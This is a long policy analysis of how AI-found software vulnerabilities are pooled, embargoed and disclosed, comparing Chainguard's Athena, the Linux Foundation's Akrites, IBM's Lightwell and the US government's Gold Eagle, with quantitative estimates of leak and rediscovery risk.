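Torvalds concluded that handling AI-found bugs on a private list was "a waste of time for everybody involved", and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes a switch to a public system. The switch does less harm than it might seem to because, according to the documentation, most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones that the finders had mistaken for security flaws. This also makes the duplicate reports weaker evidence about whether serious flaws can be kept secret.

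Lorenc and Torvalds could both be right. People around the world run similar tools on the same kernel code and send the results to one list. Athena's members mostly test their own applications, which contain different libraries in different versions, so two members are less likely to find the same flaw. Lorenc also sees only what members send him, not what others find.

Because of this last difference, low overlap within a small coalition is poor evidence that outsiders don't know about the flaws it finds. Suppose any team that searches the parsing library has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If ten members search it and one finds the flaw, the chance that at least one of the other nine also finds it is about 9%, so Chainguard would see little overlap. But if 200 teams outside Athena search the same library, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 87%. Real chances would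 be higher for easy flaws and lower for hard ones.

Chainguard could support its claim by publishing the share of findings that are duplicates, which its public totals don't reveal.

### The odds over a month

Two studies from 2017, now mainly of historical interest, estimated how often people rediscovered flaws before AI tools were good at finding them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used bug reports for browsers, Android and OpenSSL and put the yearly figure at 15% to 20%.

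If the risk is constant, a yearly chance *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365) over an embargo of *d* days. The table applies this formula to the RAND estimate, the top of the Harvard range and a pessimistic assumption of 90%. The embargo periods are Athena's 30-day head start, the 71 days PHP needed, and the 105 days between Athena's launch and its first planned disclosures.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Over 30 days | Over 71 days | Over 105 days |
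|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 90% | 17% | 36% | 48% |

A 2% risk may be acceptable if it allows a month of preparation. Across 1,000 flaws, it means that somebody else finds about 18 during the month, or about 172 at the pessimistic rate.

The risk is probably highest just after a better model comes out, though, because many people run it on the same popular software within days. That would explain the same-day duplicates on the kernel list. An embargo on a flaw found in those first days covers the weeks of highest risk, so the risk over 30 days could be well above the table's figure.

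Someone else who finds an undisclosed flaw is not necessarily an attacker. Everyone known to have found the PHP flaws before October was trying to get them fixed. But criminals and spies don't report what they find, so others may have found the flaws too.

### Early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

The closest precedent for Athena's network of security partners is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws before Microsoft patches them, so they can prepare defences. In 2025 the program came under suspicion after attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents.

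A researcher had demonstrated the SharePoint flaws in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft released its first patches on July 8. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, thought a leak from the program had helped the attackers. He pointed out that the program's first notices go out two weeks before a release, and that attacks began on July 7, the day before the patches. The attacks compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one China-based group that used the flaws to install ransomware.

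The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* describes only an investigation. The contest had also made it public in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, so attackers had about two months to look for it. The Zero Day Initiative had an interest in whether the details had leaked, because it had known them since the contest.

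Microsoft tightened the program anyway. In countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, it now sends companies a written description instead of demonstration exploit code (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Athena could do the same for partners it trusts less, but a partner without an exploit has trouble testing whether its blocking rule works. The restriction also protects less than it did in 2025, since a capable AI model may be able to turn a good description into an exploit.

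In Chainguard's *Follow the money*, Lorenc calls advance notice of a flaw "the most monetizable information in the security industry". Chainguard gives partners this notice free, and they may charge their own customers for the protection they build with it. But its value gives a dishonest employee or an intruder a reason to steal the information.

The risk of a leak also rises with the number of recipients. Suppose each organisation that learns of a flaw independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with ten recipients and about 39% with 100.

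### How the PHP secret got out

Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, says PHP's embargo eventually involved close to 100 vendors. It included so many because the project publishes only source code, and most people get PHP from a distributor such as Debian, Red Hat or Docker. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the team also told firewall companies such as Cloudflare, so that they could have blocking rules ready.

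The foundation says the process worked well until October 20, two days before the planned release. That day, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Much of the damage seems to have been accidental. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the person behind an early post denies knowing about any restrictions. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and that copies kept spreading after Calif deleted the original. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved its release up by a day.

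The embargo mostly held for ten weeks and failed near the end, when many people had to know. Even before that, somebody outside the process may have known about the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches. That was October 17, three days before the news spread. The attempt may not have succeeded, and it could have come from a leak, an independent discovery or a researcher's test.

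Chainguard had received the patch early, like other distributors. At 07:41 UTC on October 21, it published repaired PHP images, more than six hours before the coordinated release. The embargo was PHP's rather than Athena's, but Athena also depends on Chainguard to keep undisclosed flaws secret.

In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) reports Lorenc's defence that several security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, that much was already public, and that Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit. Lorenc said he notified the disclosure group immediately and made the builds available to everyone, not only customers. Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only attempts to probe and exploit the flaw, and that Chainguard had not communicated with the PHP team. The PHP security team found no working exploit before the release.

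Barnes thinks the decision was wrong because somebody is always probing, and if probing were enough to end an embargo, none would survive. Chainguard's own experiments with advisories also count against the decision, because they suggest that six hours is plenty of time to build an exploit from a repaired image. The leaks had already made the flaw less secret, so the extra harm may have been small, but the release was due that afternoon and many distributors were still packaging the fix.

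Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on October 16 that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the same issue that night with a frontier model and a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities. If a flaw that is easy to find is no longer much of a secret, Corbet is right about at least some of Athena's findings too, since Lorenc recommends equally simple prompts for finding them.

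The tip matters as much as the prompt, because it let Chainguard search one project instead of thousands. The percentages in the table assume that outsiders have no such hint. With one, they can rediscover a flaw in one night that might otherwise have taken months, even if nobody has leaked any technical details.

The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's images to work out the fix. Attackers could do the same with the early, private builds that Athena's members can install for 30 days, so every member's servers and software stores have to be secure, as well as Chainguard's portal.

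### A flow or a vault

A coalition that collects thousands of undisclosed flaws is an attractive target. Lorenc replies that the pool "is a flow" because findings leave once Chainguard has dealt with them, so a thief could take only those still under embargo. He considers a slow clearinghouse dangerous because its backlog can leak.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, shows how this works. In a system where arrivals and departures balance, the average amount held equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time that each item stays. Athena took in about 20,000 findings in the 22 days after its launch, or about 909 a day. If each stayed for 30 days, Athena would hold:

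909 findings a day × 30 days ≈ 27,000 findings

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many undisclosed flaws Athena holds. Some findings are duplicates or false alarms, others concern silent fixes already in public code, and the pace may have changed since July. But the rate is not absurd, since Lorenc said in October that Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months.

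Lorenc is right that speed reduces the danger. If Athena held each finding for ten days instead of 30, its store would shrink to about 9,000 findings. But he also wrote that a clearinghouse does not reduce its leak risk by taking fewer findings. Little's law contradicts this, because taking half as many findings and holding each for the same time would halve the store.

The flow argument also applies better to an intruder who gets in once than to one who stays. An intruder who copied the 27,000 findings on the first day and then collected new ones for 60 days would have about 82,000. Faster processing would reduce the number copied on the first day but not the number collected afterward, although more of the stolen flaws would be public by the time the intruder tried to use them.

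Chainguard doesn't fully control how long it holds a finding, because submitters set the embargo. It tries to influence them by charging for a particular timetable or a restricted list of recipients, while submitters who set no conditions pay nothing. This gives submitters a reason to accept shorter embargoes, but a large bank may consider the fee trivial. Charging also means Chainguard earns money from delay. Lorenc says something is wrong if embargo fees become a growing share of the company's revenue.

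In July, he proposed a stricter test for the pool itself: "if our pool is growing, we're failing." Two days after his post, Chainguard announced as a sign of progress that Athena's intake had doubled. Intake is not the amount held, but Athena had not yet begun disclosing flaws, so most of the real, unpublished ones it had taken in were presumably still in the pool.

In September, Lorenc wrote in The Hacker News that the public figures did not show how much Athena had been "sitting on", and that thousands more findings were waiting behind the first batch. By then, a finding that reached Athena before the June launch would have waited at least 105 days, unless it had become public some other way.

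Athena was failing his own test that summer. This doesn't prove that the pool of undisclosed flaws will keep growing, because a new system always fills up before anything leaves it. But until disclosures keep pace with arrivals, Athena is accumulating flaws more than passing them through, and Little's law doesn't yet apply.

Lorenc has promised to publish the median time from finding a flaw to shipping its fix, the share of fixes that no person handles and the share that maintainers accept. None of these would show how long flaws stay secret, because a fix can be ready months before disclosure. To show that, Chainguard would also have to publish the number of flaws under embargo and their median age, which it could do without identifying any of them.

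## Old versions, public disclosure and getting fixes to maintainers

An embargo is supposed to end with a fix everyone can use. Who has to provide that fix depends on whether the project's newest code still contains the flaw.

The title bug is still in the newest version of the bank's parsing library, so new releases will stay vulnerable until the maintainers accept a fix. The rewrite for version 3 removed another flaw, which now endangers only those who, like the bank, still run an older version.

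Chainguard did not always distinguish between these cases. In its July progress report, it traced a hypothetical flaw through the whole process, first assuming that the maintainers had already fixed it at head, then a few paragraphs later describing how Chainguard would send them a secret fix for it. By late November, Chainguard's Athena website listed a separate route for each case, with Akrites responsible for the first and Chainguard for the second.

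### Why users of old versions hear nothing

A CVE exists only if somebody asks for one. Maintainers often ask when they fix a known vulnerability, but they have no reason to if they remove a flaw by accident during a rewrite. When a model finds that flaw in an old release years later, the current code is already safe and nobody feels responsible for requesting a CVE. Such flaws go without one more out of habit than because of a rule, since most CVEs describe flaws that already have a fix. But somebody has to do the dull, unpaid work of figuring out which old versions are affected and writing the notice.

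Some developers know they have fixed a security problem but don't report it to any database. Meyers points out in *The haunting silence of CVE-Unknown* that attackers can still exploit such a flaw.

Most scanners list the packages and versions a company has installed and look each one up in a database, rather than checking the code for mistakes. If the database has no entry for the flaw, the bank's scan of version 2 gives the same result as a scan of safe software. Even a published notice can take time to show up in scans. According to Chainguard's *Faster than the advisory*, the moment that matters for most organisations is when GitHub's global advisory database takes in the notice, because scanners read from that database. A notice on the project's own page carries the same identifier but may not be in the database yet.

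The maintainers could in theory release a repaired version 2. Lorenc wrote in his September post in The Hacker News that they typically refuse, and that they are right to. They rewrote the code years ago and no longer keep a separate line of development for version 2, so they have nowhere to apply a patch. Reviving that line would mean testing and supporting software they had retired, and would encourage people to keep using it.

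### The first disclosures

Disclosures began on September 28, about two months later than Chainguard had promised at the launch. In its July progress report, the company expected to start with fixes that maintainers would have to accept, but the September batch of about 50 was to contain only silent fixes, which required no action from maintainers.

Lorenc chose low-risk flaws so that Chainguard could find out what broke before it disclosed thousands more. If a project had no way to accept fixes for old versions, Chainguard planned to publish a patch file for each flaw in a public repository, under the project's original licence. It also planned to add an OSV record to its public feed, listing every affected version. If the bank's flaw were in the batch, a scanner that reads the feed could flag version 2, and the bank's programmers could download and apply the patch.

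Lorenc said Chainguard does not present the repository as a new home for the projects, claims no role in running them and does not invite anyone to build software from it. These limits should reassure maintainers, but they are in tension with Lorenc's earlier argument in Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort*. He wrote there that almost nobody builds dependencies from source, so until a patch becomes a published build, "the fix only exists in theory." By that standard, Chainguard's paying customers received a real fix for these flaws, but most outsiders did not.

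There is a reasonable case for publishing patch files instead of free builds. If Chainguard published free builds of active projects under its own names, users would have to work out which version was genuine, and attackers would have another channel to imitate or break into. Patch files also help Linux distributors and software suppliers, who build from source and could pass the fixes on to people who don't.

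Attackers can study the patch files too. For a minor flaw, that risk is worth taking to give users a warning they would otherwise never get, but for a serious one, Athena's partners should have their blocks ready before the files are published.

Fifty is a small start compared with the 2,000 or more patches Chainguard said it had produced, which would take at least 40 weeks to publish at 50 a week. In late November, Athena said on its website that disclosures had begun but gave no running total, so it is hard to tell from the site whether the pace had picked up.

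### What the power to issue CVEs adds

Six days before the first disclosures, Chainguard announced that it was a CVE numbering authority, which lets it assign CVEs within an agreed scope without asking another organisation for each number.

Chainguard can now help decide whether a silent fix gets a CVE, within the scope of its authority. For silent fixes, this power could matter more than the patch files. An OSV record helps the bank only if its scanner reads Chainguard's feed or a database that copies it. Athena's security partners get these records faster, but the bank may not use any of their products. A CVE, by contrast, enters the system that nearly all scanners already use.

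A CVE doesn't fix the flaw, and its list of affected versions or its severity rating may be wrong. Maintainers may also resent it, because companies whose scanners flag version 2 are likely to ask the project for a fix. Chainguard has a commercial interest in new CVEs, since it sells software with few known ones. Each new CVE in an old library makes the ordinary copy look worse beside Chainguard's repaired one. Real flaws should still be disclosed, but this interest is a good reason to let outsiders challenge the entries.

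### Akrites and flaws in current code

If the newest code is vulnerable, the best result is a fix in the original project. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched Akrites on June 25 to get such fixes made. Its 19 founding backers, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, include Amazon Web Services, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Red Hat and the Rust Foundation. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both Akrites and Athena. Seed funding comes from Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation told TFiR that members must contribute experts and engineers as well as money.

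Akrites has a shared security response team and a single disclosure procedure. If five companies find the same bug, the maintainers should receive one checked report with one patch, instead of five reports and several conflicting patches.

In August, Francis Perron, who directs the team, confirmed on the oss-security mailing list that the procedure has four steps: taking in reports, removing duplicates and false alarms, preparing a fix, and disclosing the flaw on a coordinated date (Perron, 2026). One subscriber had worried that Akrites would duplicate an existing private list that gives Linux distributors early notice of flaws. Perron agreed with Coopersmith that the two do different jobs, because the distributors' list is used only at the last step, after a project has a fix.

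By default, Akrites will have a patch ready before it discloses anything to a project. This spares overloaded maintainers from receiving many findings without fixes. It could also waste time on an active project, whose maintainers might have written a better patch in an afternoon, as aiohttp's maintainers did when Trail of Bits reported flaws to them. Perron said the team would try to involve maintainers early in the work on a fix and would use bigger projects' existing reporting procedures.

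The order of Athena's own steps is more troubling. According to the July progress report, Chainguard hands a finding to Akrites after building the fix, giving security partners time to block attacks and alerting users. If that order is literal, a bank could be running a repaired copy of the parsing library before its maintainers know anything is wrong. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the maintainers hear first. Athena's website suggests that the steps overlap, with partners blocking attacks while the fix is being sent to the project. Chainguard could clear this up by committing to tell maintainers of an active project no later than it tells anyone else outside the company.

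The handover should at least bring a second check of Chainguard's work, since Akrites' procedure includes validation.

Even after a successful handover, the bank's version 2 still has the title bug. Chainguard's public offer of patch files doesn't cover this bug, because the offer is for flaws found only in old versions. Unless Chainguard extends the offer, the bank will have to adapt the maintainers' fix itself, upgrade or buy a repaired build.

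Akrites took some time to start. Perron described it as still taking shape in early August. Two weeks later, Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, reported that it would start accepting reports in September, so it could hardly have supported a large wave of fixes in July. In September, Lorenc said that Athena's most dangerous findings were going through Akrites under embargo. Athena's website still described the response team as "spinning up" in late November, though that wording may have been out of date. The site did not give the number of fixes that maintainers had accepted.

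### Reaching maintainers who are absent, busy or unwilling

Chainguard wrote in July that many maintainers are unreachable, burned out, buried in poor reports or no longer involved with their projects. It cited a major program, which it did not name, whose findings led to accepted fixes only about 6% of the time. That matches Anthropic's patch rate in May, which had doubled by November. Chainguard estimated that coordinated disclosure, done well and under time pressure, might reach half of the projects at best.

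Chainguard gave no method for the estimate, so it is a guess, though a believable one. It counts projects, not flaws or users. If the reachable half includes the most popular libraries, it could cover most of the people at risk. But abandoned projects may contain more than their share of flaws, because nobody has been fixing them.

Some maintainers can be reached but don't want AI-written material. In July, GNOME, which makes a widely used Linux desktop, changed how it handles security reports, prompting a long discussion on oss-security. According to a message in that discussion (Obenour, 2026), GNOME's security team will no longer forward reports to member projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some. GNOME also cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30, because most maintainers who fix a flaw during an embargo do so in the first 30 days. Michael Catanzaro,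 who had handled its security reports for six years, was looking for someone to take over in November.

A project with such a ban may therefore never see a finding that Akrites sends through GNOME's team, even if it is accurate. In a message quoted by Perez (2026), Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, defended these projects against the argument that rejecting truthful security reports puts their users at risk. Schwartz instead blamed the large AI and technology companies behind the Linux Foundation, and said maintainers had gone without financial support for 20 years. Schwartz thought the industry should have been paying maintainers, but was now offering to "fix it without you".

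There are practical as well as moral reasons for caution. AI-written patches that pass a project's existing tests still often fail the maintainers' new ones, and a maintainer who accepts a bad patch has to maintain the code long after the company that sent it has moved on. For projects that reject AI-written code, Akrites could have a person write a short report with a reproducible test and leave the fix to the maintainers. This would be slower, but those maintainers won't read an AI-written patch.

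Money would help, and Rebecca Rumbul, head of the Rust Foundation, welcomed Akrites partly because she expects it to bring funding and full-time support. But Obenour doubts that money is enough. Companies want a guarantee that somebody will fix a flaw within a set time, and some maintainers would refuse such a contract at any price. One person couldn't honour it, because people get ill and take holidays. Even paid maintainers might be unable to review so many patches, and users might then need temporary copies of the software that include the fixes, which Obenour thinks would be very discouraging for the original developers. The alternative is to let vetted security engineers change the project's code directly, which requires a good deal of trust. In the long term, she would prefer to remove whole classes of flaws by rewriting old code in safer programming languages, but she concedes that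 this is a huge job that existing maintainers may not want.

### The maintainer of last resort

The Linux Foundation promises that Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will release fixes for the latest version. The launch announcement does not define "critical", so it is unclear whether a library as obscure as the bank's parser would qualify.

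Lorenc had set out a more detailed design in *The Maintainer of Last Resort*. A neutral organisation would make one official fork (copy) of the project. It would write a patch or check one that came with the report, publish signed builds where developers already get their packages, and receive later reports of flaws. If the original maintainer returned, the organisation would hand the project back. Otherwise it would announce the date it would stop supporting the fork.

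Akrites has promised to step in only if a project has no active maintainer. Lorenc's design would also cover cases where a maintainer answers but can't fix the flaw in time. He didn't know whether the limit should be a week or a month, but he wanted fixed rules so that nobody had to decide case by case.

This difference explains much of the argument on oss-security. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would take over if a project did not fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but does not speak for Akrites, replied that the promise covers only packages without an active maintainer. Wheeler was right about Akrites' announcement, but Schwartz's concern fairly describes Lorenc's proposal. Since Chainguard is contributing money and engineers to this part of Akrites, maintainers have good reason to ask for the narrower rule in writing, with a definition of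 "active".

Emily Shepherd raised a different objection. In a message quoted by Rainbolt (2026), she pointed out that a project keeps its copyright and licence even if nobody maintains it. A licence may let Akrites change and redistribute the code but not release the result under the project's name. Rainbolt considered this hair-splitting. He gave the example of cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI tools had found many vulnerabilities. Its users would stay vulnerable unless someone released a fixed version. If a licence required a new name, Akrites could choose one, as the Linux Foundation did with Valkey, its fork of the Redis database.

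Rainbolt is probably right that renaming solves the legal problem, but software usually identifies the packages it depends on by name. If Akrites released a repaired parsing library under a new name, the toolkit in the bank's application would keep loading the old one until its developers switched. The companies that have never heard of the library need the fix most, and they would be the last to notice the fork.

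Capacity is another limit. Lorenc estimated that five engineers could handle one to two thousand fixes a year if each fix took a couple of hours. They would cost $2 million to $4 million, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 a fix. If they had to write most patches themselves, they might manage only a few hundred. He called both figures wild guesses. If a tenth of Athena's 21,175 validated zero-days needed this kind of help, that would be about 2,100 fixes, more than the team could handle in a year even at his higher estimate. Lorenc said 50 engineers would cost over $20 million a year, which would require government or industry-wide funding.

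To keep the work manageable, he would start with only the latest version of each package, as Akrites has promised to do. He admitted that this is almost certainly not enough, because much critical infrastructure runs on older versions.

Returning a project to its owner can be risky too. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the exhausted maintainer of xz-utils, a compression tool, then hid a backdoor in it that was discovered in 2024. A maintainer of last resort would have to check who is asking for a project back. But the service could also prevent similar attacks, because a tired maintainer could hand the code to a known organisation instead of a stranger who offers to help.

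### Lorenc's own measures of success

In Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* in July, Lorenc asked people to judge Athena by the three numbers he had promised to publish: the median time to a fix, the share of fixes that no person handles, and the share accepted upstream. He warned that the early figures would not look good.

In late November, none of the three figures appeared on Athena's website. The only statistic there was a count of 21,175 validated zero-days, and he had told customers to distrust that kind of number. Chainguard may have released the three figures elsewhere, but a prospective member would reasonably expect to find them on the page that invites organisations to join.

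The measures also need careful definitions. If Athena receives 100 real flaws, fixes 40 in two days each and leaves 60 waiting, the median time for shipped fixes is two days, even though most of the flaws have no fix. Chainguard would have to report the waiting flaws alongside the median. A high share of fixes that no person handled shows that the system is efficient, but it is desirable only if few of those fixes are wrong.

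Lorenc considers the share of fixes that maintainers accept the most important of the three, because those fixes reach people who have never heard of Chainguard. But maintainers can't accept a fix for a flaw they have already removed. Suppose 60 of 100 fixes are for old versions only, and maintainers accept 20 of the other 40. The acceptance rate is then 20% of all fixes, but 50% of the fixes maintainers could have accepted. The first batch of about 50 disclosures, all silent fixes, would have an acceptance rate of 0% however useful it was.

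Silent fixes need a different measure of success. In the Linux Foundation's launch announcement, Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wanted to judge Akrites by how many patches people install, not how many it publishes. Chainguard could judge its own disclosures the same way. Security partners such as Qualys already look for vulnerable versions on their customers' systems, so they could count how many copies of each version remain 30 and 90 days after disclosure.

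## Who should hold undisclosed flaws

A company that finds a serious flaw in somebody else's library has a working attack. It can't fix the flaw, safely publish it or responsibly ignore it. In Chainguard's *Follow the money*, Lorenc wrote that Athena sells such a company custody, meaning that it takes over the finding and handles everything that follows. By the autumn of 2026, rival vendors, a nonprofit and the US government were offering to do some or all of the same job. The choice of custodian matters because the custodian holds secrets that criminals and spies would like to steal and influences who gets protected first.

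### Lightwell, Endor and the industry alliances

Poireault counted at least five industry schemes that began within about two months, including Athena and Akrites. The largest is Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it aims to help the company's enterprise customers when the package versions they run are at risk. Chainguard already sells something similar.

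Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026) put IBM and Red Hat's commitment to Lightwell at $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Chainguard pledged $50 million and 100 engineers a few days later. Lightwell's funding comes to $250,000 per engineer, enough for little more than a year of full-time work, so many of the 20,000 will presumably work on it part-time or were already doing something similar. In July, Lorenc described Lightwell's clearinghouse as a premium service, open to a single industry and priced by the package. He is a competitor, so his account may be ungenerous.

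Endor Labs, another security company, began offering "zero-day patches" on June 25. In *Open source carries the world* (Badhwar, 2026), it promised customers a tested fix within 24 hours of reporting a flaw. The customer runs the patched copy until the maintainers release their own fix, then goes back to the official version. Endor sends the same patch to maintainers for free through Akrites. It also requires every finding it receives to enter the disclosure process.

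Two other schemes are less direct rivals. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) in June. Banks run similar software and answer to similar regulators, so it makes sense for them to work together. But hospitals use many of the same libraries and would gain little from fixes that stayed within the financial sector. NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the alliance's announced work concerns AI tools that find flaws, judge whether attackers could exploit them and help manage patches. Better tools would help any custodian, but they don't settle who should hold the findings.

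Budgets and launch dates have been easier to come by than results. The four schemes that most clearly offer to take findings from other organisations, including the government's Gold Eagle, compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who runs it | Who pays | Who benefits first | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Chainguard | Chainguard, its customers and submitters who set conditions | Members, for 30 days | More than 2,000 patches by its own count; disclosures since September |
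| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | The two companies and paying customers | Paying customers | A priced service by July, according to Lorenc |
| Gold Eagle | The US Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | Existing federal budgets | Software vendors, government agencies and critical infrastructure | Reports coming in since July |
| Endor's zero-day patches | Endor Labs | Endor's customers | The customer who reports the flaw | A waiting list for early access in June |

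### What the government built

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days from June 2 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The clearinghouse was to find and confirm flaws itself, and to coordinate searches so that participants didn't search the same code. It was also to decide which repairs were most urgent and help distribute the patches. Companies could choose whether to take part.

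Chainguard launched Athena about two weeks later and likened it to the clearinghouse in the order, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The comparison described Athena fairly, but the order gave the job to the Treasury, and Athena was already running, according to Lorenc.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in mid-July as a system to "receive and patch" vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, using the government's existing authority and resources. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that open-source software providers were taking part. A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as software that takes in AI-generated reports, helps to check them and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases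 in VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

On that description, Gold Eagle sorts findings and passes them on, while Athena also writes the fix and builds the repaired software. The two could complement each other. If Chainguard wrote a patch for the bank's version 2 of the parsing library, Gold Eagle could tell power companies and hospitals about it and urge them to install it soon. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found more support among experts for this role than for any other. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking, and its warnings would probably reach organisations that have never heard of Chainguard.

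Lorenc told the same publication that a government clearinghouse would be somewhere to take a flaw that needed national coordination, rather than the first place to report a new one. He expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". The flowchart would have to cover awkward cases such as duplicate reports. If a bank sends the title bug to Athena under a 30-day embargo and another company reports it to Gold Eagle a week later, somebody has to notice that the reports match and decide whose timetable applies.

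Katie Moussouris, who heads the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplication. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that it can coordinate only its own participants, while everyone else will keep searching whatever they like. She also warned that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the cases, lacks the funding for enough analysts. CISA has since begun moving to a new version of the reporting platform, as Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*. More automation should speed up the sorting, but people still have to persuade busy maintainers to accept fixes.

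Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, sees no need for the scheme and would rather rebuild CISA, which lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so Stamos has a stake in a private alternative, but the point about CISA doesn't depend on that stake. Researchers and maintainers have worked with CISA and CERT/CC for years, and Moussouris thinks the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the relevant experience.

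### Would companies trust the government with their findings?

Gold Eagle depends on companies volunteering what they know. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, says participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. Banks have a particular reason to hesitate because the Treasury includes an office that supervises national banks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

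A 2015 law gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats, but in September Wiley Rein warned that the law was due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. The firm also advised companies to check whether the law fully covered what they planned to send. Athena's submitters rely on a contract with Chainguard instead, and can remain anonymous. This makes it easier to take part, but doesn't protect a bank from a regulator who learns about the flaw some other way.

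Companies might also worry about what the government would do with a flaw before anyone fixes it. The order told the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency, which both collects foreign intelligence and defends government systems, and an undisclosed flaw is useful for either job. There is no sign that the NSA has used Gold Eagle's reports to break into anything, and the administration presents the scheme as entirely defensive. But a written rule against using submitted flaws for spying would be a good idea, because a finder outside the United States has little reason to rely on assurances.

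The government's own security record isn't reassuring either. Moussouris mentions that access keys for CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, a Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime took some of its systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). These incidents are weak evidence about Gold Eagle, whose disclosure cases go to a separate platform at Carnegie Mellon, but they are a reason not to assume that flaws are safer with a government than with a company.

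The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues against any state-run clearinghouse, partly because it would give officials more access to companies' private technology. It recommends decentralised disclosure under common norms, with Project Glasswing as a model. But Glasswing also created a large store of undisclosed flaws. In November, Anthropic had about 4,100 reviewed findings that it had not yet passed to maintainers. Anyone who searches thousands of projects with a strong model ends up holding undisclosed flaws, as a clearinghouse would.

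### The case for large pools

Lorenc's answer, in Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, is that the world should have "a few large ones". He gives these reasons:

1. A larger pool gives a more complete picture of the flaws in widely used libraries.
2. Each fix protects more members.
3. Volunteer maintainers would rather deal with one recognised team than with thirty strangers.
4. A larger coalition includes more companies that can block attacks.
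5. Only a well-funded operation can defend such a valuable target.
6. Rivals, regulators and governments will not accept a single pool.

Suppose ten companies each find 20 different flaws in the parsing library. Together they would have found 200, whether they put them in one pool or in two pools of 100. Combining the two pools would remove few duplicates, since Lorenc says that findings rarely overlap. The advantage of a single pool is that one team could write all the patches together and notice when two of them conflict.

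Pool size matters more for who gets early protection. If every member receives all of its pool's fixes in advance, the single pool gives ten companies 200 fixes each, or 2,000 cases of early protection. The two smaller pools together give ten companies 100 fixes each, or 1,000 cases in total. Lorenc is right that the benefit grows faster than the membership, at least if the members use the same libraries.

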